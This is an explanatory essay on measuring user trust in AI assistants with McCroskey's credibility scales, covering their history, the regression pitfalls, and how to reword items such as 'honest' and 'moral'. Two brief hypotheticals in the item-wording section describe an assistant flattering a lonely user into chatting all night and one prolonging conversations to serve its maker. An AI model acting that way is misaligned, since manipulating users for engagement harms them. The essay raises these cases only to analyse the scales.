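# Measuring user trust in AI assistants with McCroskey's credibility scales: competence, character, composure, reliance and accuracy

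## Credibility, trust, reliance and reliability

Source credibility is how believable a receiver judges a communicator to be. Researchers have measured it since the 1950s, mostly with short questionnaires on which people rate a speaker, a politician or a news outlet. The communication scholar James McCroskey developed some of the most widely used ones. Researchers can also ask users to rate AI assistants on the same items and treat the ratings as a measure of trust.

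Suppose a man asks an AI assistant 20 questions while filling in his tax return. One answer gives the wrong limit for a deduction, and he copies the figure into his return. Afterwards he rates the assistant on two seven-point scales, giving it a 6 for both "expert" and "honest". An accountant later checks the conversation and finds that 14 of the 20 answers were right. The man had used 18 of them: all 14 right answers and 4 of the 6 wrong ones.

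His two ratings measure trust, which is an attitude. The 18 answers he used measure reliance, which is behaviour, so an observer could count them without asking him anything. The assistant's accuracy on this task was 70 percent (14 right answers out of 20), whatever he thought of it. Calibration is how well trust or reliance matches accuracy. His reliance was poorly calibrated because he accepted wrong advice four times (overreliance), though he never rejected right advice (underreliance). It is harder to say whether his trust was too high, because a 6 on a seven-point scale and a 70 percent success rate have no common unit. A researcher can more easily test whether he would give a lower rating to an assistant that was right only half the time.

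The word "reliability" is confusing in this field because engineers use it for how often a system works, while psychologists use it for how closely a questionnaire's items agree. "Accuracy" is clearer when describing the assistant, and "internal consistency" is clearer when describing the questionnaire.

### From Aristotle to the rating scale

The idea that listeners judge the speaker as well as the argument goes back at least to Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, which names three qualities that make an audience believe a speaker apart from any proof: good sense, good moral character and goodwill. Aristotle derived them from what he thought were the only three causes of bad advice. A speaker who lacks good sense forms a false opinion and passes it on. One who has good sense but a bad character knows the truth and says something else. One who has both but does not wish the audience well may still fail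 to recommend the course he knows to be best. Aristotle also wrote that a speaker wins trust by being *thought* to have these qualities, so credibility in his account is a perception, and a speaker can have it without deserving it.

Experiments came much later. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students short articles on four disputed topics and varied only the source named at the end of each. For an article on whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine, some booklets named the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and others named *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. In a survey five days earlier, 93.7 percent of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1.3 percent had rated *Pravda* trustworthy.

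The main analysis covers 61 students, each of whom read four articles. Hovland and Weiss counted the share of cases in which opinion moved towards the article and subtracted the share in which it moved away. The net change was 23.0 percent for the trusted sources and 6.6 percent for the distrusted ones. The students learned about the same number of facts from both (84.0 against 81.5 percent correct on a quiz), so the source's name mainly affected whether they accepted what they read. The effect varied a good deal by topic. It was largest for submarines, at 36 percent against zero, and slightly reversed for the future of movie theaters, where a gossip columnist moved more opinions than *Fortune* magazine did. Four weeks later the students' initial scepticism towards the distrusted sources had faded, so a study that measures the effect of trust only once may miss how it changes.

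Hovland and Weiss measured trustworthiness with a single five-point item. A student who marked *Pravda* "very untrustworthy" may have thought that its writers knew nothing about submarines, or that they knew and would lie. The item cannot distinguish between these two judgments. In 1953 Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley split credibility into expertise, the ability to make valid assertions, and trustworthiness, the receiver's confidence that the source honestly intends to make them. These correspond roughly to Aristotle's good sense and good character, but leave out goodwill, which he also included.

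McCroskey developed scales that measure each part of credibility with several items. His first scales, from 1966, covered competence and character. By the mid-1970s he was using five dimensions. The sample items below come from the version he and Thomas Jenson made in 1975 for rating news sources.

| Dimension | What the rater judges | Two sample items |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Knowledge and skill | expert–inexpert; informed–uninformed |
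| Character | Honesty and goodness | unselfish–selfish; kind–cruel |
| Sociability | How pleasant the source is to deal with | friendly–unfriendly; cheerful–gloomy |
| Composure | How calm, poised and relaxed the source seems | calm–anxious; poised–nervous |
| Extroversion | How bold and talkative the source is | bold–timid; talkative–silent |

The dimension labels can be misleading. The character items in the 1975 version are mostly about kindness and virtue, so a researcher who wants to know whether users think an assistant is honest has to look for an item about honesty. In 1999 McCroskey and Jason Teven published a scale with three dimensions: competence, trustworthiness (the new name for character) and goodwill, which returned after a long absence. It has no composure items.

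Researchers disagree about how credibility relates to trust. Hanimann, Heimann and colleagues (2023), in *Believing in Credibility Measures*, reviewed 181 articles published between 1951 and 2018. They note that some scholars treat trust as a cause of credibility, some as a result of it, and some as the same thing. They propose that trust is an attitude built on past experience, while credibility is a judgement made in a particular situation. On that view, a person who rates an assistant after ten minutes of first use has judged its credibility but has hardly had time to form trust. The distinction is reasonable, but a questionnaire cannot separate trust from credibility, because daily users and newcomers answer the same questions. It is safest to report how much experience the raters had.

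### Three tools for reading the studies

McCroskey's items take the form of a semantic differential, a row of numbers with opposite adjectives at its two ends:

Inexpert 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 Expert

According to the instructions in *Source Credibility Measures*, a page on McCroskey's website, a 1 or 7 indicates a very strong feeling, a 2 or 6 a strong one, and a 3 or 5 a fairly weak one, while a 4 means the rater is undecided. The format began outside credibility research. Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum presented it in *The Measurement of Meaning* (in paperback since 1967) as a general technique that researchers could adapt to many subjects.

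The main alternative to the semantic differential is the Likert-type scale, on which respondents rate how far they agree with statements such as "This assistant is an expert". Arnold, McCroskey and Prichard, in *The Likert-Type Scale*, thought that either format could measure a speaker's credibility. They found the Likert type quicker when there is a lot to rate. By their count, attitudes to a textbook and an instructor took twelve responses on a semantic differential and two on a Likert scale. For an assistant, the choice of adjectives matters more than the format.

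Researchers use factor analysis to decide which items belong together, starting from the correlations between every pair of items. Suppose people who call an assistant "expert" also tend to call it "informed" and "trained", while their answers on "calm" and "poised" vary together but separately from the first three. Factor analysis then represents the first three items by one underlying variable, called a factor, and the other two by another. Each item has a loading on each factor, a number for how strongly the item and the factor are related. The researcher reads the items with high loadings on a factor and chooses a name for it, such as "competence".

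Published studies of credibility have reported anything from one factor to five, partly because of researchers' choices, such as which adjectives to include and whether to let the factors correlate. A composure factor cannot appear if no item measures calmness. Earlier credibility studies used orthogonal factor analysis, which forces the factors to be uncorrelated. The 1999 scale came from oblique analyses, which allow correlation, and its three dimensions do correlate. Hanimann and colleagues also report a more basic objection, that some of these dimensions accompany credibility but are not part of it. This objection applies easily to extroversion, since a talkative source is not necessarily believable.

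Multiple regression relates several ratings at once to one outcome. A researcher with three ratings from each user, and a count of how many of 20 answers each user accepted, could fit this equation:

accepted answers = b₀ + b₁ × competence + b₂ × character + b₃ × composure + error

The computer picks the coefficients, b, that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. If b₁ is 1.5, then among users who gave the same ratings for character and composure, those who rated competence one point higher accepted 1.5 more answers on average. Because this compares different users, it does not establish that raising someone's opinion of the assistant's competence would make that person accept more answers. If users fill in the questionnaire after the task, accepting answers may also have shaped their ratings.

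R squared is the share of the variance in the outcome (how much it differs between users) that the equation accounts for. If R squared is 0.25, the other three quarters of the variance is due to factors outside the equation, such as users' knowledge, how rushed they are, the difficulty of the questions, and chance. The dimension that best predicts the outcome in a study can therefore still predict rather little of it.

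Correlated predictors make coefficients hard to interpret, and credibility dimensions nearly always correlate, since people who think an assistant is expert tend to think well of it in general. With two predictors the arithmetic is short enough to follow. Put all the variables on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let r₁ and r₂ be the correlations of competence and character with reliance, and r₁₂ their correlation with each other. The coefficient for competence is then

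β₁ = (r₁ − r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

and the one for character has r₁ and r₂ exchanged. Take r₁ = 0.50, r₂ = 0.45 and r₁₂ = 0.80. Competence gets a coefficient of 0.39 and character one of 0.14, so competence looks nearly three times as important, although the two correlate almost equally with reliance. If the next sample happens to give 0.45 for competence and 0.50 for character, the coefficients change places. A shift of 0.05 in a correlation is well within ordinary sampling error for a study of a hundred people.

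R squared in this example is about 0.26. Competence alone would give 0.25 and character alone 0.20, so most of the variance they explain is shared, and no formula can determine which of them is responsible for it. This is why McCroskey warns, in *Source Credibility Measures*, against putting the scores into stepwise regression, which adds predictors one at a time and keeps those that improve the fit enough. Here it would add competence first and might well leave character out, because character would raise R squared by less than 0.01. A reader of the output could easily conclude that honesty does not matter to users. McCroskey accepts ordinary multiple regression, with all the dimensions entered together, but the overlap remains and widens the margins of error around the coefficients.

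### Attitude and behaviour

The other half of the vocabulary comes from research on automation, such as autopilots and factory controllers. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to take a risk, or as the risky act itself. Lee and See objected that such definitions confuse the effect of trust with the effects of other influences on behaviour, such as workload and self-confidence. They adopted a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs form attitudes, attitudes lead to intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this sequence, trust is an attitude and reliance is the behaviour it can lead to.

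McCroskey's items fit a little awkwardly into the sequence from belief to attitude to behaviour. "Expert" describes a characteristic of the assistant, so a rating on that item looks as much like a belief as an attitude. If it is a belief, it is even further removed from behaviour than the word "trust" suggests, and more factors can intervene. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. A user may also distrust an assistant but have no alternative.

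A mismatch between trust and capability can have serious consequences. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. At the other extreme, operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what a system can do, and distrust as trust that falls short of it. They use a separate term, resolution, for how finely a person's trust varies with capability. Someone who gives every assistant a trust rating of 5 has poor resolution, even if a 5 is right for one of them.

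More recent work on AI advice questions whether ratings can stand in for behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue that trust measurements do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, meaning whether they can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Counts of agreement do not show this either, because a user who agrees with the assistant may already have had the same answer in mind. A user who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will also do well without judging any of its answers. Only 22 of the 729 search results met the review's criteria, which included an objective measure of appropriate reliance, so the evidence on this point is still thin compared with seventy years of credibility ratings.

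Credibility ratings may still help to explain why one user accepts an answer that another rejects. But the ratings could predict reliance very well even if neither was related to accuracy, as would happen if users trusted and obeyed whichever assistant sounded most confident. A study of trust in an assistant therefore needs to test which dimension of credibility predicts how much people rely on it, and whether their trust and reliance rise and fall with its accuracy.

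## How McCroskey found that competence and character predict most

The claim that competence and character matter most dates from December 1972, when McCroskey, Jensen and Todd wrote *The Generalizability of Source Credibility Scales for Public Figures*. They asked people to rate politicians, then worked out which ratings best predicted how the raters expected to respond to those politicians.

### Six samples and nine questions

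The study had six samples. Two were adults in Illinois (212 and 550 people), and four were students at Illinois State University, the University of Southern California, Hampton (a historically Black college in Virginia) and Nihon University in Japan. This range is the study's main strength, because a researcher who tests only one group of students cannot tell whether other people use the scales differently.

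Each person rated only one politician, so the analysis can show that people who think their politician honest expect to listen to that politician more than other people expect to listen to theirs. But because nobody rated two politicians, it can't show that a voter comparing two candidates will listen to the one she finds more honest. A user choosing between two AI assistants is making the same kind of comparison, so the 1972 results apply to that choice only indirectly.

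McCroskey and his colleagues first used principal components analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, to decide which adjectives belonged together. The method finds the weighted sum of all the items that varies most from rater to rater. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first component often reflects little more than a general good or bad impression, which makes it hard to name. Varimax rotation then turns the components, keeping them uncorrelated, until each item correlates strongly with as few of them as possible.

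People also answered nine questions about their likely behaviour towards the politician, including one about the politician's value as a source of information. McCroskey and his colleagues used stepwise regression to predict these answers. Nine questions in six samples allow 54 equations, but these are weaker evidence than 54 independent equations would be, because the same people answered all nine questions in each sample. If the 212 adults in one sample happened to care unusually strongly about honesty, character would predict well in all nine of their equations.

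### The equations

The multiple correlation is the correlation between the answers an equation predicts and the answers people gave. In the 1972 study it mostly ran from .5 to .7. Its square, R squared, is the share of the variance in the answers that the equation accounts for, so the ratings usually accounted for 25 to 49 percent.

For the politician's value as a source of information, the equation from Peoria, a city in Illinois, was

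value = 0.10 + 1.18 × character − 0.24 × extroversion + 0.38 × competence

In an invented example, Ruth and Carl each rate a politician from 1 to 7 on each dimension. Ruth thinks her politician is able but not very honest, while Carl thinks his is honest but not very able.

| | Ruth | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Character | 3 | 5 |
| Competence | 5 | 3 |
| Extroversion | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of the three ratings | 12 | 12 |
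| Predicted value as a source | 4.58 | 6.18 |

Ruth's prediction is 0.10 + 3.54 − 0.96 + 1.90, and Carl's is 0.10 + 5.90 − 0.96 + 1.14. Carl's is 1.60 higher, although their ratings add up to the same total. A researcher who added the ratings into one credibility score would have missed this difference. *Source Credibility Measures* warns against adding the 1999 dimensions for a similar reason, comparing it to adding apples and oranges.

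In this equation, one point of character counts for about as much as three points of competence (1.18 divided by 0.38). The comparison is fair only if the two sets of ratings are about equally spread out. If nearly everyone in Peoria rated character close to 4 while competence ratings ranged from 1 to 7, competence could account for as much of the variation in the answers as character, despite its smaller coefficient. But competence ratings would need about three times the spread to match character, which seems unlikely when the same people rate both on the same kind of scale.

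The equation would still be wrong about many individuals. Suppose the multiple correlation is .6, in the middle of the reported range, and the answers have a standard deviation of 1.5. The typical error of a prediction is then 1.5 × √(1 − 0.36), or 1.2 points. Guessing the average answer for everybody would give a typical error of 1.5. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a rater like Carl would give a higher answer than a rater like Ruth about five times out of six.

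In Peoria, as was usual in the American samples where character formed a separate factor, character outweighed competence. The coefficient for competence was sometimes negative in these samples. The usual summary, that competence and character predict most, therefore overstates the role of competence in many of the equations. For politicians in 1972, it would be more accurate to say that character predicted most and competence came a distant and inconsistent second.

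In two of the six samples, competence and character merged into a single factor, because people who thought a politician able also tended to think the politician good. The merged factor may have predicted people's answers well, but those samples cannot show whether competence or character was responsible. That leaves at most four samples for comparing the two. If competence and character were equally important, each would have an even chance of coming out ahead in any sample, and one or the other would lead in all four one time in eight. The lead for character is therefore suggestive, but four samples are too few to establish it.

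Composure seldom entered the equations, and when it did, its weight was small and often negative. Some of these entries may be due to chance. If the computer adds every predictor that passes a test at the 5 percent level, a dimension unrelated to any of the answers will enter two or three of 54 equations by luck.

The ranking also depends on which dimensions were compared, and goodwill was not one of them. People who judge a politician to be of good character probably also think the politician cares about them, so some of character's predictive power in 1972 may come from goodwill.

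### Intentions instead of actions

All nine outcomes were people's own estimates of what they would do. In Lee and See's terms, these are intentions, the step before reliance. McCroskey, Jensen and Todd recognised the problem and asked for later studies to measure actual behaviour. Hovland and Weiss had come closer to measuring behaviour twenty years earlier, by recording whether people's opinions changed after they read an article.

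Self-reports are a particular problem here because the same people supplied both the ratings and the reports of the behaviour being predicted. A voter who likes a politician may mark every favourable adjective and also say she would listen to the politician. Her answers will agree whether or not competence and character affect what she does.

A short calculation shows how much of the result this could explain. Suppose that general liking accounts for half the variance in each rating and half the variance in each answer about likely behaviour, and that nothing else connects them. Any two of these measures will then correlate at .5. With competence and character as the predictors, R squared is

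(0.5² + 0.5² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.33

which gives a multiple correlation of .58. With five dimensions of this kind it rises to .65. Both figures fall inside the range that the 1972 study reported, although in this example nobody's answer depends on competence or character at all.

General liking is a less convincing explanation of why character predicted more than competence. If liking were the only influence and affected all the ratings equally, the dimensions would have equal coefficients apart from chance. Liking could explain the lead for character only if it affected the character ratings more. This is possible, because people who dislike a politician may still admit that she knows her subject but are less likely to call her kind and virtuous. A voter's party could have the same effect, since a politician's supporters and opponents may agree about his experience but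 disagree strongly about his morals.

A researcher can remove much of this ambiguity by collecting the ratings first, waiting a week or two, and then giving people a real chance to act on what the source tells them. The delay makes it harder for people to remember their earlier answers and stay consistent with them. People also stand to lose something if they act and are wrong, unlike when they fill in a form.

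### How stepwise regression handles overlapping ratings

Stepwise regression does little harm when the dimensions are uncorrelated, because each one improves the prediction by the same amount no matter when it enters the model. When they are correlated, the improvement attributed to the first one entered includes the predictive power it shares with the others, and a small chance difference between samples can change which one enters first.

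Overlap between predictors is called collinearity, and it can also reverse the sign of a coefficient. This is the likeliest explanation for some of the negative weights on competence. Here are six invented raters:

| Rater | Character | Competence | Likelihood of listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

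Raters who see more competence are generally more likely to listen. The correlation between the two columns is .83. But the equation that fits these six people exactly is

likelihood = 1 + 2 × character − 1 × competence

The coefficient for competence is negative because it reflects differences only between people who gave character the same score. Raters 1 and 2 both gave character a 2, and the one who scored competence higher was less likely to listen. The same is true of raters 3 and 4, and of raters 5 and 6. Across the whole group, the people who see the most competence are among the most likely to listen, but anyone who looked only at the equation might conclude that competence discourages listening.

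In a regression with two standardised predictors, the coefficient for competence is negative whenever r₁ is smaller than r₂ × r₁₂, where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of competence and character with the outcome, and r₁₂ is the correlation between competence and character. If competence and character correlate at .8, the coefficient is negative when r₁ is less than four fifths of r₂. If they correlate at .5, r₁ has to be less than half of r₂. The more the two dimensions overlap, the smaller the difference needed to make the coefficient negative.

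Suppose competence correlates .40 with the outcome and character .60, and the two correlate .80 with each other. Together, their multiple correlation with the outcome is .61, which is typical of the 1972 study.

| | Correlation with the outcome | Coefficient | Drop in R squared if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | .40 | −0.22 | 0.02 |
| Character | .60 | 0.78 | 0.22 |

With 212 people, the negative coefficient for competence would be significant at the 5 percent level, so a stepwise program would add character first and then competence with a minus sign. Yet adding competence improves the prediction very little, and competence on its own is associated with a higher likelihood of listening. The last column shows each dimension's contribution better than the coefficients do. The two dimensions share a further 0.14 of R squared.

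A coefficient's sign can also flip by chance. Suppose the population correlation for competence is .50, with the other two still at .60 and .80. The true coefficient is then 0.06. In a random sample of 212 people, its standard error is about 0.09, so about one sample in four would produce a negative coefficient. With 550 people, about one in six would. If competence and character were uncorrelated, the standard error would be three fifths as large.

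Varimax rotation keeps the components uncorrelated, so collinearity could not have flipped a sign in the 1972 study if McCroskey and his colleagues had put component scores into the regression. The Peoria equation suggests that they instead added up or averaged the raw items for each dimension. Component scores average zero, so the constant in an equation built on them equals the average answer. The Peoria constant of 0.10 would then mean an average answer of almost exactly zero, which makes sense only if the answer scale ran from negative to positive numbers.

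Scores made that way correlate even when the components do not. Suppose competence and character have four items each, and every item loads 0.70 on its own component and 0.35 on the other. Two items from the same scale then correlate at 0.70² + 0.35², or 0.61, and two items from different scales at 2 × 0.70 × 0.35, or 0.49. Averaging four items cancels much of the noise in the individual answers, so the two scale scores correlate at about 0.69. The two scores can therefore overlap heavily even when the loadings clearly place every item in one dimension.

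McCroskey later warned against stepwise regression on the 1999 scale, but the reason he gave in *Source Credibility Measures*, that collinearity violates the procedure's assumptions, isn't quite right. The arithmetic of regression breaks down only when one predictor is an exact combination of the others, and ordinary multiple regression has the same limit. Stepwise regression does more damage only because it can drop a dimension over a tiny difference.

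Ordinary regression has a less obvious weakness. It can make one dimension look more important than another because its scale has higher internal consistency. Researchers usually measure internal consistency with alpha, a statistic that is close to 1 when the items of a scale agree well. *Source Credibility Measures* puts the usual range for the 1999 scales at .80 to .94. Suppose competence and character are in truth equally important, with a correlation of .55 each with reliance and .80 with each other, but competence has an alpha of .80 and character one of .94. Random error weakens the observed correlations for competence more, so the coefficients come out at 0.24 for competence and 0.37 for character. They differ only because the researcher measured character with less random error.

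McCroskey also accepts simple correlations, which are the best protection against misreading an equation. If researchers report each dimension's correlation with reliance next to its coefficient and margin of error, readers can see whether a negative sign reflects a negative relationship or only overlap with other dimensions. Researchers with two groups of users can also fit the equation in the first group and use it, unchanged, to predict reliance in the second. Coefficients that were large by chance will predict worse there. The 1972 data would suit this test well, because the Peoria coefficients could have been tested on the other Illinois adults and then on the students in Japan.

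### Sociability in 1975 and a narrower definition in 1981

McCroskey revisited the 1972 ranking in 1975, when he and Jenson published *Image of Mass Media News Sources*, which used the same five dimensions for news. Later accounts of that study put sociability alongside competence and character among the dimensions that mattered most. If they are right, three dimensions mattered most when people rated news sources, compared with two when people rated politicians in 1972.

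The difference may be smaller than it looks. The kindness items on the 1975 character scale are close in meaning to "friendly" and "good-natured" on the sociability scale, and some researchers combine the two into one scale. When two dimensions overlap this much, a regression can easily assign their shared predictive power to character in one study and to sociability in the next. Or people may really want different things from a newsreader, whom they watch at home every evening, than from a politician. McCroskey and Jenson cautioned researchers not to assume that the available scales would suit every kind of source.

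Also in 1972, Baudhuin and Davis found four dimensions when people rated a similar source and only two when they rated a dissimilar one. If the number of dimensions depends on who is being rated, their order of importance probably depends on it too, and has to be measured again for each new kind of source. That includes AI assistants, which differ from a 1972 politician even more than a newsreader does.

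In 1979 McCroskey and Young complained that the field lacked a clear theoretical definition of credibility. In *Ethos and Credibility* (1981) they questioned whether all five dimensions belonged to it, arguing that the extra ones measure person perception, meaning how people see one another in general. Researchers had collected adjectives that people use to describe others and asked raters to apply them to a speaker. They then treated every group of adjectives that factor analysis produced as part of credibility. But if a questionnaire includes "tall" and "heavy", factor analysis may well produce a dimension of size, which isn't part of being believable.

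McCroskey and Young started instead from Aristotle's theory. Dumdum and Garcia (2011), in a study of how Filipino viewers judge television news, quote McCroskey and Young's description of Aristotle's three qualities as "perceptual sources of influence on a receiver". The three qualities do not include sociability, composure or extroversion.

This argument is about what the word "credibility" should cover, so no regression could prove it right or wrong. A source's pleasant manner might influence people strongly without being part of its credibility, just as a medicine's price might influence whether patients take it without being part of its safety. So the 1975 result for sociability doesn't contradict the 1981 definition. Likewise, leaving composure out of the definition is no reason to think composure doesn't affect what people do.

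The 1972 equations give less reason to think so than they appear to. Composure might matter because people take a calm speaker to be a competent one. Suppose composure correlates at .5 with competence, competence correlates at .6 with reliance, and composure affects reliance only by making the source seem more competent. Composure will then correlate with reliance at .5 × .6, or .30. But once competence is in the equation, the coefficient for composure is

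(0.30 − 0.60 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0

A stepwise program would add competence and leave composure out, even though making the source calmer would make people rely on it more. With a little sampling error, composure's coefficient would come out slightly above or below zero. The 1972 study found small, irregular and sometimes negative weights for composure, which would be equally expected if composure had no effect at all.

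An experiment can tell the two cases apart. If a researcher gives half the users calm answers and the other half the same answers in a nervous tone, any difference in reliance is due to the tone, whether or not it works through perceived competence. The researcher should compare the two groups without adjusting for the competence ratings, because adjusting would remove any effect composure has through perceived competence.

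## Choosing items that make sense for an AI assistant

The 1972 study ranked the dimensions for politicians. To rank them for AI assistants, a researcher first needs items that users can sensibly answer about software. McCroskey and his co-authors published four versions of the scales worth considering.

| Version | Source that people rated | Dimensions | Use in a study of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Speakers | Authoritativeness (an early name for competence), character | Separates knowledge from goodness, but leaves out composure and goodwill |
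| 1972 | Politicians | Competence, character, sociability, composure, extroversion | Allows comparison with the 1972 equations |
| 1975 | News sources | The same five | Has composure items, but no item about honesty |
| 1999 | The rater's manager, in the form on McCroskey's website | Competence, goodwill, trustworthiness | Has items about honesty and caring, but none about composure |

These are the items of the 1975 and 1999 versions, with only the favourable end of each pair:

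| Dimension | 1975 (22 items) | 1999 (18 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | qualified, expert, reliable, believable, intellectual, valuable, informed | intelligent, trained, expert, informed, competent, bright |
| Character (trustworthiness in 1999) | kind, sympathetic, unselfish, virtuous | honest, trustworthy, honorable, moral, ethical, genuine |
| Goodwill | none | cares about me, has my interests at heart, not self-centered, concerned with me, sensitive, understanding |
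| Sociability | friendly, cheerful, good-natured | none |
| Composure | composed, calm, relaxed, poised | none |
| Extroversion | aggressive, bold, talkative, verbal | none |

The two competence lists share only "expert" and "informed", and the two character lists share no items. The 1975 character items are closer to the 1999 goodwill items than to the 1999 items about honesty. If users rely on assistants that seem to care about them, researchers using the 1975 items would attribute that reliance to character, and those using the 1999 items would attribute it to goodwill. According to *Source Credibility Dimensions in Marketing Communication* (Eisend, 2006), researchers have also given different names, such as "character" and "trustworthiness", to dimensions with identical items.

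The 1999 scale is the better starting point for most studies of AI, because researchers usually want to separate honesty from competence. Measuring composure as well means adding the four 1975 items, which makes 22 in all. Only three of the 28 earlier factor analyses that Eisend lists produced a dimension called composure, and two of those were by McCroskey and colleagues, on teachers and on news sources. But this is weak evidence against composure, since most researchers probably never asked about calmness.

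### What a user could mean by "honest"

The 1999 form asks people to rate "your manager". Replacing this with "the assistant" is easy, but several of the adjectives then become ambiguous or, some researchers think, meaningless. *Understanding Human-AI Trust in Education* (Pitts and Motamedi, 2025) quotes an argument by McKnight and colleagues that technologies cannot care about a person or have integrity "because they lack volition".

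Credibility is a perception, so a credibility scale can work even if the assistant has no honesty to perceive, as long as users have something definite in mind when they answer and it is roughly the same thing for all of them. There is some evidence that their answers carry information. Pitts and Motamedi surveyed 229 undergraduates about chatbots, asking about human-like qualities (ability, benevolence and integrity) and system-like ones (functionality, helpfulness and reliability). The human-like qualities better predicted whether students intended to trust the chatbot, while the system-like ones better predicted whether they intended to use it and found it useful. These were all self-reports from one survey, but the answers would probably not have predicted anything if the questions had been meaningless.

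Users may not mean the same thing when they rate an assistant's honesty. Suppose an assistant gives two people the same wrong limit for a tax deduction, in the same words. One rates it dishonest because what it told her was false, while the other rates it honest because he thinks it simply made a mistake. Their ratings differ by four points even though they agree about everything the assistant did. A third user might call it honest because it often writes "I'm not sure about this", which is a judgement of its wording. A fourth might call it dishonest because he suspects the company of hiding paid recommendations.

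Many people seem to lean towards the first user's reading. Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024), in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, asked people to rate human and AI agents on 33 pairs of adjectives. Factor analysis produced a cognitive factor, with items such as "competent" and "reliable", and an affective one, with items such as "caring" and "empathetic". "Honest" loaded at 0.69 on the cognitive factor and 0.18 on the affective one. In the ratings of AI agents alone, the loadings were 0.74 and 0.10. So people who rated an agent as competent generally rated it as honest too. This could be because they took "honest" to mean "gives correct answers", or because the descriptions they read presented each agent as good or bad in several ways at once.

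"Moral" is harder to interpret. A user could mean that the assistant refuses harmful requests or shares her views on abortion, which are judgments about the model, or that the company was wrong to train it on other people's books. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, started from a framework that included machine ethics but concluded that they could not phrase it in a way users could judge reliably. They asked about compliance with laws and regulations instead. That question is clearer, but it leaves out most of what people mean by "moral". For example, an assistant that flatters a lonely man into talking to it all night may not break any law. Most users also can't tell whether an answer complies with the regulations.

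"Unselfish" makes most sense as a question about whose interests the assistant serves. If it recommends its maker's products, or keeps a conversation going for no good reason, a user might well call it selfish, although the selfishness would be the company's. "Has my interests at heart" is ambiguous in the same way, and its score also reflects warm wording. One user may give it a 7 because the assistant asked how she was feeling, while another may give it a 2 because the service is free and he assumes somebody is paying for it.

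When an assistant communicates in text, users have little besides its wording to judge whether it is "calm". They can't see shaking hands or hear a cracking voice, though a voice assistant does have a tone. An assistant that apologises in every second sentence might strike users as anxious, but most assistants don't do this, so nearly everyone may choose 6 or 7 for "calm". Composure would then fail to predict reliance because the ratings hardly vary, even if a nervous-sounding assistant would put people off. A small pilot study would reveal this problem early.

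Finally, "trained" in AI means that a model has been adjusted using large amounts of data, so even bad language models are trained. A user who knows this may give every assistant a 7, while one who doesn't may take the word to mean "qualified", as McCroskey presumably intended. The item then partly measures how much the rater knows about machine learning. "Genuine", whose opposite on the form is "phony", has a similar defect, since a user could call an assistant phony merely because it isn't a person.

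### Keeping, rewording or splitting the items

The easiest option is to keep the 1999 items and change only the instruction. According to James C. McCroskey's *Communication Research Measures*, researchers may use the scales for free and without individual permission, and should cite the original publication. Unchanged items also allow a fair comparison between an assistant and a human adviser, such as a tax accountant. The drawback is that it is unclear what a rating of 3 for "moral" means when applied to an assistant.

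Rewording an item makes its meaning clearer but narrower. "Honest" could become "tells me when it is guessing", and "trained" could become "knowledgeable". The new honesty item is easier to answer, and the researcher can check the answers against what the assistant did. But it covers only one kind of honesty, and scores depend heavily on the assistant's phrasing, so an assistant that adds "I may be wrong" to everything would score well. A researcher can test how much the change matters by giving half the users the old item and half the new one. If the two versions relate differently to the other items or to reliance, they measure different things, and results from older studies no longer apply.

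A "does not apply" box shows how many users find an item meaningless. Without it, those users have to choose a number, and many will choose 4, which officially means "undecided". Suppose 60 of 200 users think "moral" makes no sense for software and mark 4, while the other 140 give an average of 5.5. The overall average is then 5.05, almost half a point lower than the average from the users who actually rated the assistant.

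The drawback of a "does not apply" box is missing data. If 10 percent of users tick it for each of the six trustworthiness items, and their choices are independent across items, only about 53 percent will have rated all six (0.9 to the sixth power). Those users may also be unusual, because people who see the assistant as something like a person will find more of the items meaningful. An analysis restricted to them could exaggerate how much honesty matters to users in general. It would be better to offer the box in a pilot study, reword or drop the items that many people reject, and leave the box out of the main study.

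Eisend's study offers a useful model for such a pilot. He collected items from 29 credibility scales and had 98 left after translating them into German. He then asked 35 students whether each word was familiar and whether it suited a source of communication. He dropped every word that more than a quarter of them found unfamiliar, which left 64. Familiarity is not the main problem for an assistant, since users will probably know words like "honest". It would help to ask ten or twenty users to say aloud what they were thinking of when they chose a number.

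Asking about the model and the company separately addresses another ambiguity. Suppose a woman trusts an assistant's tax answers but doesn't trust the company with her bank statements. If she can give only one rating for "trustworthy", she has to average the two. Separate ratings could show a researcher that her reliance on the advice depends on her opinion of the model and her willingness to upload documents on her opinion of the company.

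If participants rate both the model and the company on all 18 items, they must answer 36, which is a lot to ask after a tiring task. The company's competence is usually less interesting, so a researcher could ask about the company using only the 12 items for trustworthiness and goodwill, which reduces the total to 30. Marketing researchers have also developed an eight-item scale for corporate credibility, but it is easier to compare the model and the company when both are rated on the same items.

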